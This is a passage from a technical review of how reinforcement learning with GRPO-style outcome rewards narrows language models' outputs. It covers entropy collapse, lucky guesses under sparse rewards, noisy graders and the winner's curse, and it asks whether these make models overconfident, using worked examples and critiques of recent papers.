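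$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i A_i$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward and $A_i$ is the advantage. The factor $p_i$ is there because the policy samples answer $i$ that often, and each sample adds its own push.

In the prime number example, 23 and 29 have the same advantage, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But the score for 23 rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the score for 29 at only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The score for 27 falls at a rate of 0.16. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers changes at the difference between their rates,

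$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

so 23 pulls away from 29 at a rate of 0.04, although both are right. The lead then feeds itself, because a more common answer gets more samples and therefore a larger push.

Solving the equation for this example gives the path in the table. The last column gives the training needed to reach each row, as a multiple of the training needed to cut errors from 20% to 1%.

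| Chance of 27 (wrong) | Chance of 23 | Chance of 29 | Training so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |

At first, both right answers become more likely as 27 becomes less likely. Then the probability of 29 starts to fall too. By the time the error rate is down to 1%, 23 is nearly 4 times as likely as 29, up from 1.7 times at the start.

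### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that once one answer has a lead, the ratio between its probability and any other answer's grows exponentially until it has all the probability. That would follow if the advantages stayed fixed, but they change as the probabilities do. With a 0/1 reward, the advantage of a right answer is 1 minus the success rate, which is the current error rate. As errors disappear, the updates that separate 23 from 29 shrink to zero too.

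In the exact equation the push never quite reaches zero, so 29 would vanish with unlimited training, but this would take a very long time. Its probability eventually shrinks only as the square root of the error rate, which itself falls more and more slowly. Going from 1% errors to 0.1% takes about eight times as much training as going from 20% to 1%, and 29 still has a tenth of the probability afterwards. A real run might well stop before that.

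Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't depend on rewards being unequal, but their own equation contradicts this in the extreme case. If every answer the model gives is right, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change, however uneven they are. Sinha and colleagues add that the equation holds whether or not training includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. But either one changes the objective, so the equation for plain expected reward no longer describes the training run.

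GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't make the stronger claim true. For a single question and a large group, it multiplies all three rates by the same number, so the model follows the same path at a different speed. The division does make updates shrink more slowly as errors become rare, but by then most small groups contain no wrong answer and produce no update.

The model may narrow more than the table suggests, though, because it doesn't keep a separate set of scores for each question. Lochab and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems and went through them twice, so each problem led to at most two updates. Any narrowing in a run like that must come mainly from habits the model uses across many problems, such as setting up equations before trying small cases. Groups on hard problems still contain errors and produce updates, so a habit can keep getting stronger long after the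 model has stopped making mistakes on the easy problems.

### What chance adds

The equation describes average updates, but each real update depends on a handful of samples. Lochab and colleagues describe how this sampling can create a cycle. In a group of $K$ rollouts, an answer with probability $p$ appears $Kp$ times on average. Each correct rollout gets the same advantage, so the correct answer that appears more often gets a larger total push. It then becomes more common in the next group, and the gap widens. Eventually the rarer answer's probability falls well below $1/K$, and most groups don't contain it. With groups of eight, a correct answer with a 1% chance appears in about 8% of groups. In the rest, it gets no push and loses probability whenever the other correct answers gain.

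Lochab and colleagues call this last stage irreversible, which slightly overstates it. An answer that appears in 8% of groups can still gain probability when it does appear, but recovery would take repeated lucky samples.

They tested the cycle on a policy small enough to observe completely. It chose one of 20 tokens, three of which were right, and they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds for each starting point. When the probabilities of the three right tokens started in the ratio 4:2:1, the token that started most likely also finished most likely in every run. The entropy over the right tokens ended at 16% of its maximum, so that token held roughly 96% of the probability of a right answer. With a milder starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the initial leader again finished most likely in every run. The entropy ended at 32% of its maximum, and the leader held roughly 90%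 of the probability of a right answer.

Five runs started with the three right tokens equally probable. The exact equation predicts that they will stay equal, because equal probabilities get equal updates. But every run collapsed onto a single token. It was the same token in three runs and each of the others in one, so which token prevailed was a matter of chance. Sampling noise is therefore enough to start the process, even if a model has no initial preference for one solution over another.

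These runs confirm that narrowing can be severe within a few hundred steps, at least for a policy trained on the same question at every step. They don't show how much a language model narrows when it is trained on each question twice.

### Why token entropy falls

The same feedback operates on individual tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a formula for it. If token entropy $H$ is measured with natural logarithms, a small increase in the score $z_i$ changes it at the rate $-p_i(\ln p_i + H)$. Since $-H$ is the average of $\ln p_i$, that rate is negative for tokens with an above-average log-probability and positive for the others. In other words, boosting a likely token lowers entropy and boosting an unlikely one raises it. Adding up the effects of one update on all the tokens gives

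$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i(\ln p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i = -\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

Here Cov is the covariance under the policy, which is positive when the tokens with high probability are also the ones whose scores go up most. Under the policy gradient with step size $\eta$, each score changes by $\eta\, p_i A_i$, so

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$$

The formula also applies to whole answers. In the prime number example, the covariance is +0.032, so entropy falls. If 27 were the only right answer and the starting probabilities were the same, every $p_i A_i$ would change sign. The covariance would then be −0.032, and entropy would rise at first as the model moved probability from two common wrong answers to a rare right one.

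So entropy falls when the model's probabilities are already a decent guide to what is right. Cui and colleagues suggest that the covariance is high early in training because the model's confidence is well calibrated, which makes it safe to strengthen what the model already believes. They also found a higher covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones.

Their direct test used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled that of the drop in entropy. Both were large early on and shrank later, but that is fairly weak evidence that one determines the other. The derivation also assumes that each context has its own scores, which isn't true of a neural network. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) partly eases this concern. Its predictions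 treated tokens one at a time, ignoring the weights they share, and still matched the trend in entropy over real training batches.

Cui and colleagues measured how the covariance was distributed over tokens for Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, using a version of the formula without the extra factor of $p$. The average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.2% averaged 3.1 and the top half averaged 0.15. These figures imply that the top half contributed about +0.076 to the overall average and the bottom half about −0.073. The fall in entropy is therefore a small difference between two large, opposite effects. The top 0.2% contributed about 0.006, twice the overall average, so removing them would have turned the predicted fall into a rise. This is why methods that restrain only the highest-covariance tokens, such as Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, can have such a large effect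 on entropy.

### A law relating entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues also measured how quickly entropy falls. They trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming tasks. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those figures were 94% and 93%.

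Within each run, accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, followed entropy along the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with two constants, $a$ and $b$, fitted to the model and its training data. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. A drop in entropy from 1.0 to 0.9 buys $0.26a$ of accuracy, while a drop from 0.1 to zero buys $0.11a$. When no entropy is left, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward, and they conclude that a run which has exhausted its entropy has little left to gain.

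A curve with two free constants will fit many pairs of quantities that change smoothly in opposite directions, so a good fit alone is not surprising. Cui and colleagues ran a harder test by fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and using it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for maths and 1.2 for programming.

The curve was also the same for GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, a method that adds rewards for intermediate steps. RLOO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so dividing by it can't be the reason entropy falls as accuracy rises. This is some of the best evidence that the narrowing of outputs and the bias in GRPO's advantage estimate are separate problems.

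The law describes runs in which nobody intervened to maintain entropy, so it doesn't establish that accuracy can rise only if entropy falls. Cui and colleagues themselves say that it may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other starting models or with off-policy training data. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy kept improving and ended up higher than in the run without the bonus. So models can learn without losing entropy, although they usually do lose it.

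### Are mastered tokens to blame?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a different diagnosis in *UloRL*, a Tencent report on training models to write very long responses. They blame over-training on "well-mastered positive tokens", which are tokens in correct responses to which the model already gives a probability of at least 0.99. They argue that pushing such a token's probability closer to 1 teaches the model almost nothing but sharpens the distribution.

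They tested this on three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. In all three, entropy gradually fell during ordinary training but rose when the update excluded the mastered tokens.

The result is clear, but it doesn't favour this account over the covariance-based one. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the change in entropy from a single sampled token is, to first order, its advantage multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the token and its context. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, rewarding the common token lowers entropy by 0.04 and rewarding the rare one raises it by 0.36, with both figures multiplied by the step size and the advantage. The rare token has nine times the effect, but the model samples the common one nine times as often, so the effects cancel if the two have the same average advantage.

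At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the ratio is 99 to 1. Du and colleagues' mask removes a great many tiny downward pushes on entropy and leaves the rare, large upward ones in place. The covariance formula predicts that entropy will then rise, and it did. The experiment shows that mastered tokens contribute to the balance between these pushes, but not that training on them is excessive, because without them entropy kept rising, which Du and colleagues found made training unstable.

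Their final method therefore applies the mask only when a response's entropy is below a target of 0.2. This kept entropy steady and seems to have helped accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on AIME 2025 before training, 78.6% after training without the mask, and 82.8% after training with it. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the corresponding scores were 50.7%, 57.1% and 60.2%. Du and colleagues did not measure calibration.

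### Rewarding rare right answers more

If narrowing comes from the factor $p_i$ in the gradient, an obvious remedy is to cancel it. Sinha and colleagues do this with inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. The scores then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

which is zero when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. With a 0/1 reward, that means equal shares for all the right answers and nothing for the wrong ones.

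In practice the method estimates each answer's probability from its share of the group. Suppose ten rollouts on the prime number question contain five 23s, three 29s and two 27s. Each 23 earns 1/0.5 = 2, each 29 earns 1/0.3 = 3.33 and each 27 earns 0. The average is 2, so before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0 for 23, +1.33 for 29 and −2 for 27. All the probability taken from the wrong answer goes to the rarer right one. The correction also works when the group contains no errors. With seven 23s and three 29s, the advantages would be −0.57 and +1.33, whereas under plain GRPO they would all be zero.

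The improvement is large on tasks with many right answers. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for hypotheses consistent with some evidence and counts how many of the valid ones the model finds. With the method, the model found 90.0% of valid answers when reconstructing stacks of blocks from a top view, compared with 31.6% with GRPO. It found 60.7% on Boolean expressions, compared with 9.5%, and 43.9% on causal graphs, compared with 16.0%. However, the causal graph result is the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2% with no clear pattern, so the method probably needs tuning for each task.

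The method would change nothing for ordinary maths questions with only one right final answer. Every group would contain at most two different rewards, so GRPO's division would cancel the scaling, just as it cancelled He and colleagues' error penalties. Preserving different solutions to such a question requires deciding which solutions count as different, which is much harder than comparing final answers.

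Partial credit would cause another problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each of 50 possible wrong answers earns 0.1 for correct formatting. If probabilities were proportional to reward, the right answer would have a probability of only one sixth, so the method requires a reward of exactly zero for wrong answers.

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), works on whole responses without sorting them into types. Its objective adds a penalty for unequal probabilities among the correct responses. The unique best policy under that objective gives every correct response the same probability and every wrong one zero. In each group, UCPO keeps the total advantage of the correct rollouts the same but gives a larger share to the less likely ones. A setting $\tau$ controls how much of the total it redistributes.

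Three models were trained on the same 10,000 maths problems and tested on five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

| Starting model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
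| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO improved pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 fell by 2 points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the others. The most prominent result, a 10-point gain on AIME 2024 for the 7B DeepSeek model, amounts to three of 30 problems. Correct solutions to the same problem also overlapped less, with the average share of equations unique to one solution rising from 0.182 to 0.215. These gains are real but modest, and because the comparison leaves out the untrained models, we can't tell how much of the variety lost to GRPO they recover.

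One reason for the modest size may be that the update rule is weaker than the objective. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, and UCPO leaves the total for correct rollouts unchanged. For a policy with separate scores, as in the prime number example, 23's lead over 29 therefore still grows, at $1-\tau$ times the original rate. Lochab and colleagues used $\tau = 0.2$ for the smallest model, which would leave 80% of the drift in place. When every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and UCPO has no effect. In the 20-token experiment, higher values of $\tau$ did keep the probabilities of the three correct tokens closer to equal, with almost no probability going to wrong ones.

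### Lost variety is not yet miscalibration

A model that has stopped answering 29 has lost a right answer, but it hasn't become overconfident, because 23 is also right. If anything, narrowing makes agreement between samples a better confidence score here. Before training, the most common answer's share of the samples is 0.5, which is far too low for an answer that is always right. When errors have fallen to 1%, its share is 0.78, which is closer. Cui and colleagues describe the low-entropy policy as overly confident, but they measured its entropy and accuracy, not whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Lochab and colleagues measured calibration.

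The loss of diversity matters in its own right for some uses. A scientist who wants every hypothesis that fits the data needs a model that doesn't always propose the same one, and a developer who samples 64 attempts and checks each gains little if they are all alike.

The average update makes probability less concentrated among wrong answers. Suppose that 27 is again the only right answer. The two wrong answers, 23 and 29, have the same negative advantage, so the more common one gets the larger push downwards (0.10 against 0.06). The factor that widens the gap between right answers therefore narrows the gap between wrong ones. Maximising expected reward on a question doesn't make a model settle more firmly on a common wrong answer to that question, which would be a calibration problem.

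Lost variety could still lead to confident errors indirectly. When ten samples reach the same answer by different methods, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. But training could make one method dominant because it worked on the training questions. On a question where that method fails, all ten samples may then share the same flaw and agree on the same wrong answer.

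## Explanation four: sparse rewards select lucky guesses

A model sometimes reaches the right answer through a flawed argument or a guess, and an outcome reward gives that response full reward. The fourth explanation concerns hard questions, where correct answers are rare and each one gets a large advantage. If many of those answers are lucky, training reinforces the guesses along with any confident wording around them. This explanation is based on a decision theory result about choosing between uncertain options.

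### Expecting 0.85 and getting 0

Suppose a manager has to choose one of three projects, each with a true value of 0. The manager doesn't know this and has only an estimate for each project, which is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. With ten projects, the average shortfall grows to 1.54.

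*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these examples and proves that the average disappointment is never negative, even if the projects differ in value. The best-looking project has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best project, and a true value no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best project's error. The truly best project's error averages zero, so the best-looking project's error averages zero or more.

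Shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose a manager is choosing between two equally good projects, and each project's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the manager will pick one that is. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

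In training, the options are rollouts, and the update selects among them using each one's reward, a single 0 or 1 that is a noisy estimate of how well its approach works. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group use approaches that succeed 5% of the time. At least one rollout succeeds in 34% of such groups, so the best reward in a group averages 0.34, while each approach has an expected reward of 0.05. This can happen even with a perfect answer key, because the luck is in how the reasoning reached the answer.

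### The weight of a lone success

A group produces an update only if it contains both right and wrong rollouts. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance of this for $n$ independent rollouts with success rate $p$:

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies the formula to a question with a 5% success rate.

| Group size | Groups that produce an update | Share of those with one success | Advantage of a lone success |
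|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 83% | 2.65 |
| 16 | 56% | 66% | 3.87 |
| 32 | 81% | 40% | 5.57 |

The last column is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which follows from GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, the lone success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. The success gets the same advantage whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed.

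In an evenly split group, each right rollout gets only 1, but the four together have a combined advantage of 4, so lone successes are less powerful than the per-rollout comparison suggests. Sparsity concentrates the group's whole positive push on one response, including all its accidental features. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this concentration worse but doesn't create it. Without the division, the lone success would still get 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each right rollout in an even group.

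Researchers disagree about whether lone successes are good to learn from. *sGPO* (2026) chooses a group size that yields one success on average, which means 20 rollouts at a 5% success rate, because a successful rollout then gets the largest advantage for the least computation. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives a signal-to-noise ratio that rises with the number of successes, since there is nothing to average a single success with. *TRiMS* (2026) links lone successes to unstable training and divides by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. The last two papers seem right about the quality of what the model learns, because a larger advantage makes the update larger without adding evidence that its direction is right.

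Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. With groups of 32 rollouts per task, the model completed 79.5% of a set of test tasks. With groups of eight, its completion rate was 16.4 points lower. Leaving the hardest tasks out of training lowered the rate by 6.0 points, although earlier work with smaller groups had found those tasks harmful. These results fit the idea that hard tasks harm training when a group has too few successes to compare. But each setting had only one run, and the smaller groups also gave the model a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of lucky successes.

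### How many right answers are guesses?

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call the part of the update that comes from guessing the spurious advantage. If the model reasons its way to the answer with probability $p_r$, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $p_g$, its success rate is

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

On a question with four options, a model that reasons out the answer 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise is right 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its right answers are guesses.

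Such guesses are too common to count as rare successes. In a group of 16, guessing alone produces four right answers on average, and exactly one only about 5% of the time. With four right answers, each gets an advantage of 1.73, compared with the 3.87 for a lone success that Wang and colleagues emphasise. A lucky success is rare only if the question has more possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, a random guess is right 4.8% of the time, so a model with a 5% success rate may be guessing almost every time.

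Wang and colleagues looked for such questions in MATH, a standard training set of competition problems. Of the 7,399 answers they could parse, 56% belonged to categories they considered guessable, such as small integers and simple fractions. The weighted average of their estimates for each category implies that a random guess of the right form would succeed on about 1.5% of the whole set. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems, so a random pick among those ten would be right about 2% of the time, although Wang and colleagues report 20.6% as the score for this strategy.

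Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right rollout an advantage of 1 and scales the penalties so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. With $n^+$ right and $n^-$ wrong rollouts, this is the same as multiplying all of GRPO's advantages in the group by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, which reduces the weight of groups with few successes and increases the weight of groups with many. If 15 of 16 rollouts are right, the wrong one gets −15, compared with −3.87 under GRPO. A correct guess and a sound derivation in the same group still get equal credit.

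SignBalance did improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues used it to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, and the model averaged 36.6% across eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 43.8% and 42.8%. The smaller model's gains were largest on multiple-choice tests such as SAT maths, where it scored 71.9% against 65.6%. The published SAT scores are all consistent with a 64-question test, on which that gap would be four questions. Almost none of the training problems were multiple-choice, so the gain can hardly come from discounting lucky picks during training. The results are stronger evidence for weighting groups differently than for the explanation about guessing.

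### When the environment is lucky or unlucky

Luck can also come from outside the model. An agent that uses software tools may fail because a tool broke, and a faulty grader may mark a correct result as wrong. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested both with a 2-billion-parameter agent that handles orders, refunds and support tickets in a simulated office. In one condition, 25% of eligible tool calls encountered a fault. In the other, the grader marked 10% of successful results as failures.

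For each condition, Sakib compared giving each of the eight rollouts in a group its own random tool faults and grading errors with giving all eight the same ones. As with the manager's correlated estimates, noise that all the rollouts share can't make one look better than another. Before training, the draw of tool faults explained 33–38% of the variation in reward on the same task, so sharing the faults could remove a substantial part of that variation.

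The faulty grader made some advantages depend on luck. When its errors were independent, rewards differed within 55.8% of the groups in which all eight rollouts had succeeded. If only one of the eight was marked as a failure, it got an advantage of −2.47 despite having succeeded. When the errors were shared, rewards did not differ within any of the 3,989 groups in which all eight had succeeded.

The effect on learning was much smaller. With the faulty grader, agents trained on shared errors reached a final true success rate of 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for independent errors and 89.9% for training without noise. With tool faults, sharing raised the final success rate from 61.8% to 66.8%. Neither comparison met Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning, which required a minimum average gain and an improvement in all three seeds. Repeating one run on different hardware changed its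 result by more than the average difference between the two grader conditions, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

Sakib shows mathematically why so much luck in the rewards might do little harm. If the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean, a grader that misses 10% of successes at random shrinks the average update by 10% without changing its direction. Passing some failures at random has the same kind of effect, because the average reward still rises linearly with the true reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which these random errors change, so the direction is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Sakib's agents were trained with that division and still learned well from the faulty grader.

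### An action tried once

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of lone success, in which an agent meets a situation many times but tries the successful action only once. The paper examines GiGPO, a method that compares the outcomes of different actions in the same situation. In its example, seven of eight rollouts choose action A, and six of those succeed. The remaining rollout chooses action B and also succeeds.

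With a 0/1 reward, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. B's one success gives it a total of +0.38, while A's six successes and one failure sum to −0.38. The update therefore favours B, even though A succeeded in six of seven attempts. Li and colleagues call this a bias and report that situations with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training, as the agent came to repeat certain actions.

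"Noise" describes this example better than "bias". Suppose B works half the time. When it fails and A's results are unchanged, B gets −1.73. Its average is then (0.38 − 1.73)/2, or about −0.68, so over many groups training correctly makes B rarer. But a few lucky results can change the policy before the unlucky ones arrive.

Li and colleagues' remedy resembles the one Smith and Winkler proposed for the manager, which is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Li and colleagues' method moves an action's average result towards the average for the situation, and moves it further if the action has fewer trials. In the example, the situation's average is 0.875, and B's score falls from 1 to 0.92. But the method then divides by the spread of the adjusted scores, which cancels most of the correction, so B's advantage is 1.34, compared with 1.40 without the adjustment. A second component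 reduces the weight of situations in which the same action has mixed results, and by its formula B's advantage shrinks to about 0.03.

The complete method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 87.5% to 92.7%, averaged over three seeds. Each component alone added about 2 points. Increasing the group size from 8 to 10 raised GiGPO's success rate by 3.1 points. These results are decent evidence that thinly supported successes slow learning, though they concern success rates, not confidence.

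### Does doubt suffer by association?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a positive advantage therefore strengthens stock phrases and unsupported explanations along with the useful parts. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) points out that a negative advantage penalises harmless phrases such as "The answer is". Expressions of doubt might be penalised in the same way.

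Suppose a group has four right rollouts, one of which hedges, and four wrong ones, three of which hedge. Each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages sum to 1 − 3 = −2 for the hedged rollouts and 3 − 1 = +2 for the unhedged ones. Hedging appears to do worse because it occurs mostly in wrong answers, which is where honest hedging should occur.

This is a deduction from the update rule, and it needs a further step, because training adjusts the probability of a phrase given the text before it. Suppose that at some point in a response the model hedges with probability $h$. Let $a_h$ be its chance of ending up right if it hedges there, and $a_p$ its chance if it continues plainly. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average push on the score for hedging is proportional to

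$$h(1-h)(a_h - a_p)$$

So the result depends on whether the hedge comes before or after the answer. If it comes after, the two chances are equal and the average push is zero, as it is for stated confidence. In the example, the model hedges after three in four wrong answers. The three hedged responses each push the score for hedging down by 0.25, and the unhedged one pushes it up by 0.75, so they cancel. The total of −2 means that wrong answers and the wording that follows them become rarer, not that the model becomes less likely to hedge after a wrong answer.

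Training makes a hedge at the start of a response rarer if responses that open with "I'm not sure" are right less often than those that open plainly, for example 25% of the time versus 75%. A phrase such as "let me check that" becomes more common if it helps the model catch mistakes.

On average, then, an outcome reward removes doubt that leads to worse answers and strengthens doubt that leads to better ones, although changes to the model's answers can also affect its hedges because both depend on the same weights. Some methods try to target the penalty for failure more precisely. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) directs it at tokens that the model wrote confidently in failed attempts. The tokens it penalised most were digits and fragments of names, such as those in wrong years and wrong people's names.

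Nyandwi and colleagues found that hedging inside reasoning grew, so training on reasoning doesn't always eliminate doubt. Their finding isn't a direct test of the deduction, because most of the growth came before reinforcement learning. A direct test would count hedges at each position before and after outcome training, and compare rollouts that share the same text up to that point. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sakib made such a count.

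### Where the analogy with the manager breaks down

In Smith and Winkler's example, the manager loses nothing by choosing the best-looking project, since the other two are also worth 0. The manager's only mistake is expecting the project to be worth 0.85. A policy trained by RLVR has no equivalent estimate, because the reward changes its weights without requiring it to report how much reward it expects. PPO does use a second network to predict the reward, but that network isn't part of the model people use.

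Fresh samples also give a habit that was rewarded by luck many chances to fail. Suppose every approach to a question succeeds 5% of the time. With the mean subtracted, a success gets +0.95 and a failure −0.05 in a large group, so each approach averages 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0. If some other approach works more often, the mean is higher and the lucky habit's average falls below zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reverse this for a fixed 0/1 reward, though it can when the model predicts the probability of an uncertain event.

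The averaging can fail when a model is trained on few samples. In Lochab and colleagues' small experiment, chance alone decided which of three equally good answers came to dominate. A real training run may use each question only once or twice, so it may end before later samples correct the effects of early chance.

Repeated passes over the same data can also preserve an error. If the answer key contains a mistake, every pass rewards the same wrong answer, and extra rollouts only increase the model's confidence in it. Similarly, a flawed method that happens to give the right answer to one question earns the reward each time that question returns, and only other questions can expose the flaw. Pu and colleagues' model saw the same 90 tasks at each of its 90 training steps, so any such error had many chances to be reinforced. But the model improved greatly on new tasks, so lucky shortcuts can't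 have been most of what it learned.

### Choosing the best version of a model

The optimizer's curse applies most directly to developers who try several versions of a model or prompt and keep the one with the best score. Statisticians often call this case the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a small set of questions.

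When that set had 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so the system was mostly choosing among changes that had no effect or made things worse. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the overestimate on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

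These systems changed prompts and left the model's weights alone, but choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in training, involves the same kind of selection. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they reported SignBalance's scores, which probably inflates all their scores. The comparison with GRPO is less affected, because they treated both methods alike and SignBalance stayed ahead through most of training. The usual safeguard is to choose with one set of data and evaluate with another. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes this safeguard for policies that assign treatments to people.

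In all these cases, the developer ends up overconfident about the model, but none of these papers shows that lucky successes raise the model's own stated confidence. Wang and colleagues list the model's confidence and uncertainty among the things they haven't yet measured, and Sakib, Li and colleagues, and Pu and colleagues mainly report success rates.

Luck also doesn't seem necessary for overconfidence. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model became nearly certain of its answers on HotpotQA, even though it succeeded often from the start and its training left out the division by the standard deviation that can give successes extra weight. Researchers could test whether sparse rewards add to overconfidence by training copies of the same model on easy or hard questions, or with small or large groups but the same total number of rollouts, and then comparing the confidence the copies state on new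 questions.

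## Does keeping entropy high keep a model calibrated?

Keeping entropy high during training should prevent overconfidence if the narrowing of a model's outputs causes it. If the two merely occur together, higher entropy will make the outputs more varied but leave the model overconfident. The explanations so far give some support to each possibility. Maximising reward does concentrate probability, but Bereket and Leskovec got calibrated predictions by changing the advantage estimate rather than by adding entropy.

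The evidence supports a limited causal link between entropy and calibration. Falling entropy can make agreement between samples overstate the chance of being right, but only on questions where accuracy hasn't risen as much as agreement. Falling entropy has much less to do with the confidence a model states.

### When sharpening outruns accuracy

Suppose a model faces many questions, each with two plausible answers. On every question it gives one answer in 60% of its attempts and the other in 40%, and the favoured answer is right on 60% of the questions. The share of attempts that give the favoured answer is then a calibrated confidence score for it. Now suppose training triples the log odds, which sharpens the split to 77/23. If the favoured answer is still right on only 60% of the questions, the model is overconfident by 17 percentage points. If training also raises that accuracy to 77%,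 the model stays calibrated, even though entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.78 bits in both cases.

A 0/1 reward favours this sharpening even if the model has learned nothing about which answers are right. Sharpening raises the chance that a single attempt is right from 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) to 55%. That chance peaks at 60%, when the model always gives its favoured answer and is overconfident by 40 points. If the model could treat each question separately, training would make its wrong favourites rarer. Here it can't tell the questions where its favourite is right from the ones where it is wrong, so the updates from both act on the same weights, and their net effect is to make the favourite more likely.

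This may partly explain why lowering entropy can raise scores without an answer key. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and improved results on five maths and science benchmarks. The paper warns that the method can fail catastrophically when a model is confidently wrong.

Sharpening makes a model overconfident on new questions only if it spreads beyond the questions the model has learned to answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that it will, because a very large gap between the probabilities of two responses to a training prompt carries over to similar prompts, where the right answer may be different. That argument is plausible, but the paper's proof that training must end with all the probability on one response is unconvincing, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

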